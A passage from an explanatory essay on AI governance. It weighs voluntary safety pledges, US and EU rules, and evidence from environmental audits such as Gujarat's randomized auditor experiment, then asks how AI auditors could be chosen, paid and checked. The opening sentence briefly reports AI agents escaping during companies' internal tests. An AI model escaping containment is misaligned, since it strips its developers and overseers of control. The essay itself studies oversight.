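But Constantin reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, and that some argue its research exemption covers a company's internal tests. If they are right, European law doesn't cover internal testing, the stage at which the agents escaped, and the public there has to rely on the companies' promises.

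### The federal "voluntary framework"

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

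A company could still legally refuse to join the framework, but it now knew that the government could take its models off the market. Suppose a company would lose 10 units by giving officials early access, while refusing would bring a 20% chance of an order that would make it lose 100. The average loss from refusing would then be 20 units, so the company would take part.

This system can be tougher than SB 53, which gives nobody the power to block a release. It is also less predictable, because legislators didn't set the conditions for approval and officials can pressure one company and not another. The government proposed the framework itself and relied on powers that long predate the AI pledges, so this isn't a clear case of a pledge becoming law.

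In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress or the courts struck down both state laws without replacing them with a federal duty, American companies could go back to treating their safety frameworks as voluntary, at least for models they don't offer in Europe.

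## What outside checks and penalties add

A voluntary scheme can have its own checks and penalties, so companies can make their promises more reliable without a law. Coglianese and Nash point out that environmental programmes vary widely. Some use outside auditors, make members disclose their performance or remove those that fall behind, while others have weak entry requirements and little oversight.

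A scheme can add four things to a pledge: disclosure in a standard form, so that outsiders can compare companies; an outside audit of those disclosures; publication of the auditor's findings; and a penalty for failure.

### Why an audit needs the other parts

In the sign-or-keep example, a company saves 10 units by breaking its promise and loses 30 if outsiders find out. Suppose an auditor now checks on it. The average cost of breaking the promise is the chance that the auditor finds the breach, times the chance that outsiders hear about it, times what the company then loses:

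| Scheme | Auditor finds the breach | Outsiders hear about it | Loss if they do | Average cost of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good audit, kept private | 60% | 10% | 30 | 1.8 |
| Good audit, published | 60% | 100% | 30 | 18 |
| Poor audit, published | 20% | 100% | 30 | 6 |
| Poor audit, published, with a fine of 40 | 20% | 100% | 70 | 14 |

The company keeps its promise only if it would lose more than 10 on average by breaking it, so only the published good audit and the poor audit with a fine are enough. The private good audit gives the company less reason to keep its promise than the published poor one.

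This assumes that the company breaks its promise on purpose. If its managers don't know that staff are skipping tests, a private audit may be all they need to fix the problem.

### Plants with an audited management system

ISO 14001, the environmental standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification, relies mainly on audits. A plant must review its environmental practices, plan improvements, decide who is responsible for them and have a way of correcting problems. It can declare that it meets the standard, but the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages it to have an outside auditor certify this. Certified plants have another audit every year, but the standard has no clear penalty for those that fall short.

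In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified plants obeyed the law better than others. They studied 3,709 American plants covered by air pollution rules, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. In 2000 and 2001, the certified plants were in breach of the rules 11.4% of the time, and the others 12.5%.

That gap is small, but the plants that sought certification weren't typical. Those with middling records or frequent inspections were the most likely to join. After adjusting for such differences, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

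Most of that estimate comes from the adjustment, which implies that without certification these plants would have been in breach nearly a fifth of the time, far more often than the uncertified ones. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, the researchers assumed that a plant's emissions influenced whether it joined but didn't otherwise affect whether it obeyed the law. They argued that American air rules mostly dictate equipment and record-keeping rather than amounts of pollution. But a plant with high emissions may also have more equipment that can break down, which would make the estimate less reliable. The researchers also didn't know which other voluntary programmes the plants had joined.

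The finding may still be compatible with the record of Responsible Care, where certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents, because the studies measured different things. If the law mainly requires the right equipment and paperwork, a system for tracking them should help a plant obey it, even if the plant pollutes as much as before. An audit of this kind might likewise help an AI company follow its own safety framework without improving the framework.

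The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from the audits and how much from the management system. Potoski and Prakash think the system helped plants that broke rules out of ignorance, while the audits discouraged deliberate breaches. Setting up a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and a government official told them that large plants spent about $1 million.

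### Self-policing under the eye of inspectors

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants that had promised to police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed lower penalties for companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

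So close inspection seems to have helped, but a threat at the moment of signing did not. Short and Toffel think coercion can weaken a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A selection effect could also explain the pattern, because a company that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away, while one that signs without pressure is more likely to intend to comply.

Coglianese and Nash reviewed research on many voluntary programmes and reached a similar view of inspection. They concluded that the programmes work best when the government can verify members' claims and funds that work, and when binding rules are a real possibility. Voluntary programmes also cost money to run. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about $352 million on its own in 2006, including advertising, recruitment and grants.

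Self-policing may not be able to replace government inspection, because inspection may be part of what makes self-policing work. Auditors may also do the least good at the companies with the worst records, even though those companies need them most.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A company that hires its own auditor can replace that auditor the next year. Researchers tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

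The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a licence, which the regulator could take away for false reporting, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

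Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the auditor's readings.
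- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
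|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: re-checked readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.) The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that couldn't choose their auditors, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

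About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened to close it or ordered its electricity cut off in fewer than 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if it was polluting enough to risk losing its power supply. The direction of the fall is more certain than its size, which depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1%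 of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the cost of cutting pollution.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. The changes probably depend on each other. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody re-checked their work, a plant could bribe its auditor. Auditors known for leniency would still attract business, despite the re-checks, if plants could choose them. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had no comparison group for that change.

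Re-checks can be a strong deterrent even when they are fairly rare. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked.

### When a penalty makes companies disclose less

The threat of punishment can make a firm reveal less. The economists Lyon and Maxwell showed this in 2011 with a model of a firm that decides what to disclose about its environmental record, knowing that a campaign group may investigate and punish it for hiding the bad parts.

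Suppose an AI company runs two safety tests and gets one good result and one bad one. It would gain 10 units of goodwill by publishing the good result and lose 15 by publishing the bad one. If it publishes only the good one, there is a 50% chance that a watchdog will find out and penalize it.

| What the company publishes | Average payoff with a penalty of 10 | Average payoff with a penalty of 30 |
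|---|---|---|
| Both results | −5 | −5 |
| Only the good result | 5 | −5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the small penalty, the company publishes the good result and hides the bad one, while with the large penalty it publishes nothing. The public is then no longer misled by seeing only the good result, but it also loses the accurate information in that result.

The company can safely stay silent here because outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring disclosure in a standard form removes that excuse. If every company must run both tests and publish both results, anyone can see that a missing result is a breach. If the penalty for leaving one out is reliably 30 units, the company does best by publishing both. Lyon and Maxwell also suggest that governments might encourage management systems like ISO 14001, because a firm with such a system can't easily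 claim that it didn't know about a problem.

Another approach is to go easier on companies that admit violations. Potoski and Prakash note that about 25 American states gave legal protection to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations they had found through audits. Plants in those states broke the air pollution rules more often, but this may be because states with poor compliance were more likely to offer the protection.

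### Who would pick and pay an AI auditor

The most developed AI proposals differ in how much control they leave to the companies. The September 2026 accord leaves them a lot, since each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more independent check, an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms must join before they can deal with the public. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that, by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

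FINRA's own inspectors examine its members, whose fees pay for the work, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI body could copy only some of these features, so the last row below shows what a close copy would involve:

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | Possible fine, closure or loss of power |
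| Gujarat, reformed | Random assignment | A central fund | The plant and the regulator | The same |
| September 2026 accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board | No set penalty |
| AI body closely modelled on FINRA | The body | Member companies, through fees | The body and its government overseer; the public, in disciplinary cases | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

The accord's arrangement is close to Gujarat's old system, but without a regulator to read the report. AI auditors may still be more honest than Gujarat's were. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and each has a reputation to protect. METR, for example, published an unflattering review of Anthropic's evidence. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more reason to do good work when there are only a few of them. But they think recent American history, including the credit rating agencies'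 record before the 2008 financial crisis, shows that this isn't enough without oversight.

The board committee could also make a difference, because directors who ignore a written warning risk a shareholder lawsuit. An unfavorable report might therefore lead to changes even if the public never hears of it. This is more likely for problems that would cost the company money than for dangers that mainly affect other people.

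A body like FINRA would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it might hesitate to fail a member's model. It would have only half a dozen large members, so losing one could cut its budget by a sixth or more. FINRA can be strict because a firm it expels generally can't keep selling investments to the public. An AI company that left a purely voluntary body could keep selling its models, much as banks that left their climate alliance kept lending. Expulsion would therefore be a much stronger threat if a law required membership.

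Some proposals would put the checkers inside the companies. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their development work, Rubio-Licht reported. Dario Amodei has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test that a visiting auditor would miss, but might also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators every few years would reduce that risk, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

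Elon Musk of xAI suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a reason to look for them. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on a rival that will also be testing them. Few companies would want a competitor to study an unreleased product.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a reward instead of a fine. The government would license several private certifiers, and a developer that chose to meet a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse its models. A company that lost its certificate would presumably lose that protection, so the certifier would have a real penalty to impose even though joining was voluntary.

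Ball wants certifiers to compete on cost, standards and methods, which could help them keep up with a fast-moving technology. But if developers can choose among them, the most lenient certifier may win the most business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this and relies on the government to oversee the certifiers. Protecting companies from lawsuits also weakens a reason for them to prevent misuse. The protection wouldn't cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where no customer was misusing the model.

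### What an AI auditor could measure

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the numbers. AI auditors have no agreed measure of danger. A second team could re-run the same tests on the same model, which would reveal invented or careless results. But if the tests don't detect a dangerous ability, both teams will miss it, even if they are honest.

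The company also controls what the auditor sees. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. An AI company could show its auditor a version of a model with strong safeguards while its staff used another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty technical methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari found that these are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. Unannounced checks and access to internal records would make it harder for a company to mislead its auditor.

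Publishing the results is also harder for AI than for pollution control, because a full account of how a model's safeguards fail could help an attacker or a competitor. One compromise is to let the auditor disclose what the company has redacted, as METR did with Anthropic. Another is to publish the auditor's verdict and send the evidence to a government body.

Even a good audit doesn't oblige a company to fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen listed include measurement standards, ways to tell the right outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to correct the problems.

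The accord's signers could copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. They could pay into a shared fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team re-run a random fifth of the tests. This would cost little for companies of their size. But they couldn't easily copy Gujarat's regulator, which had cut off the power or water at about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment began.
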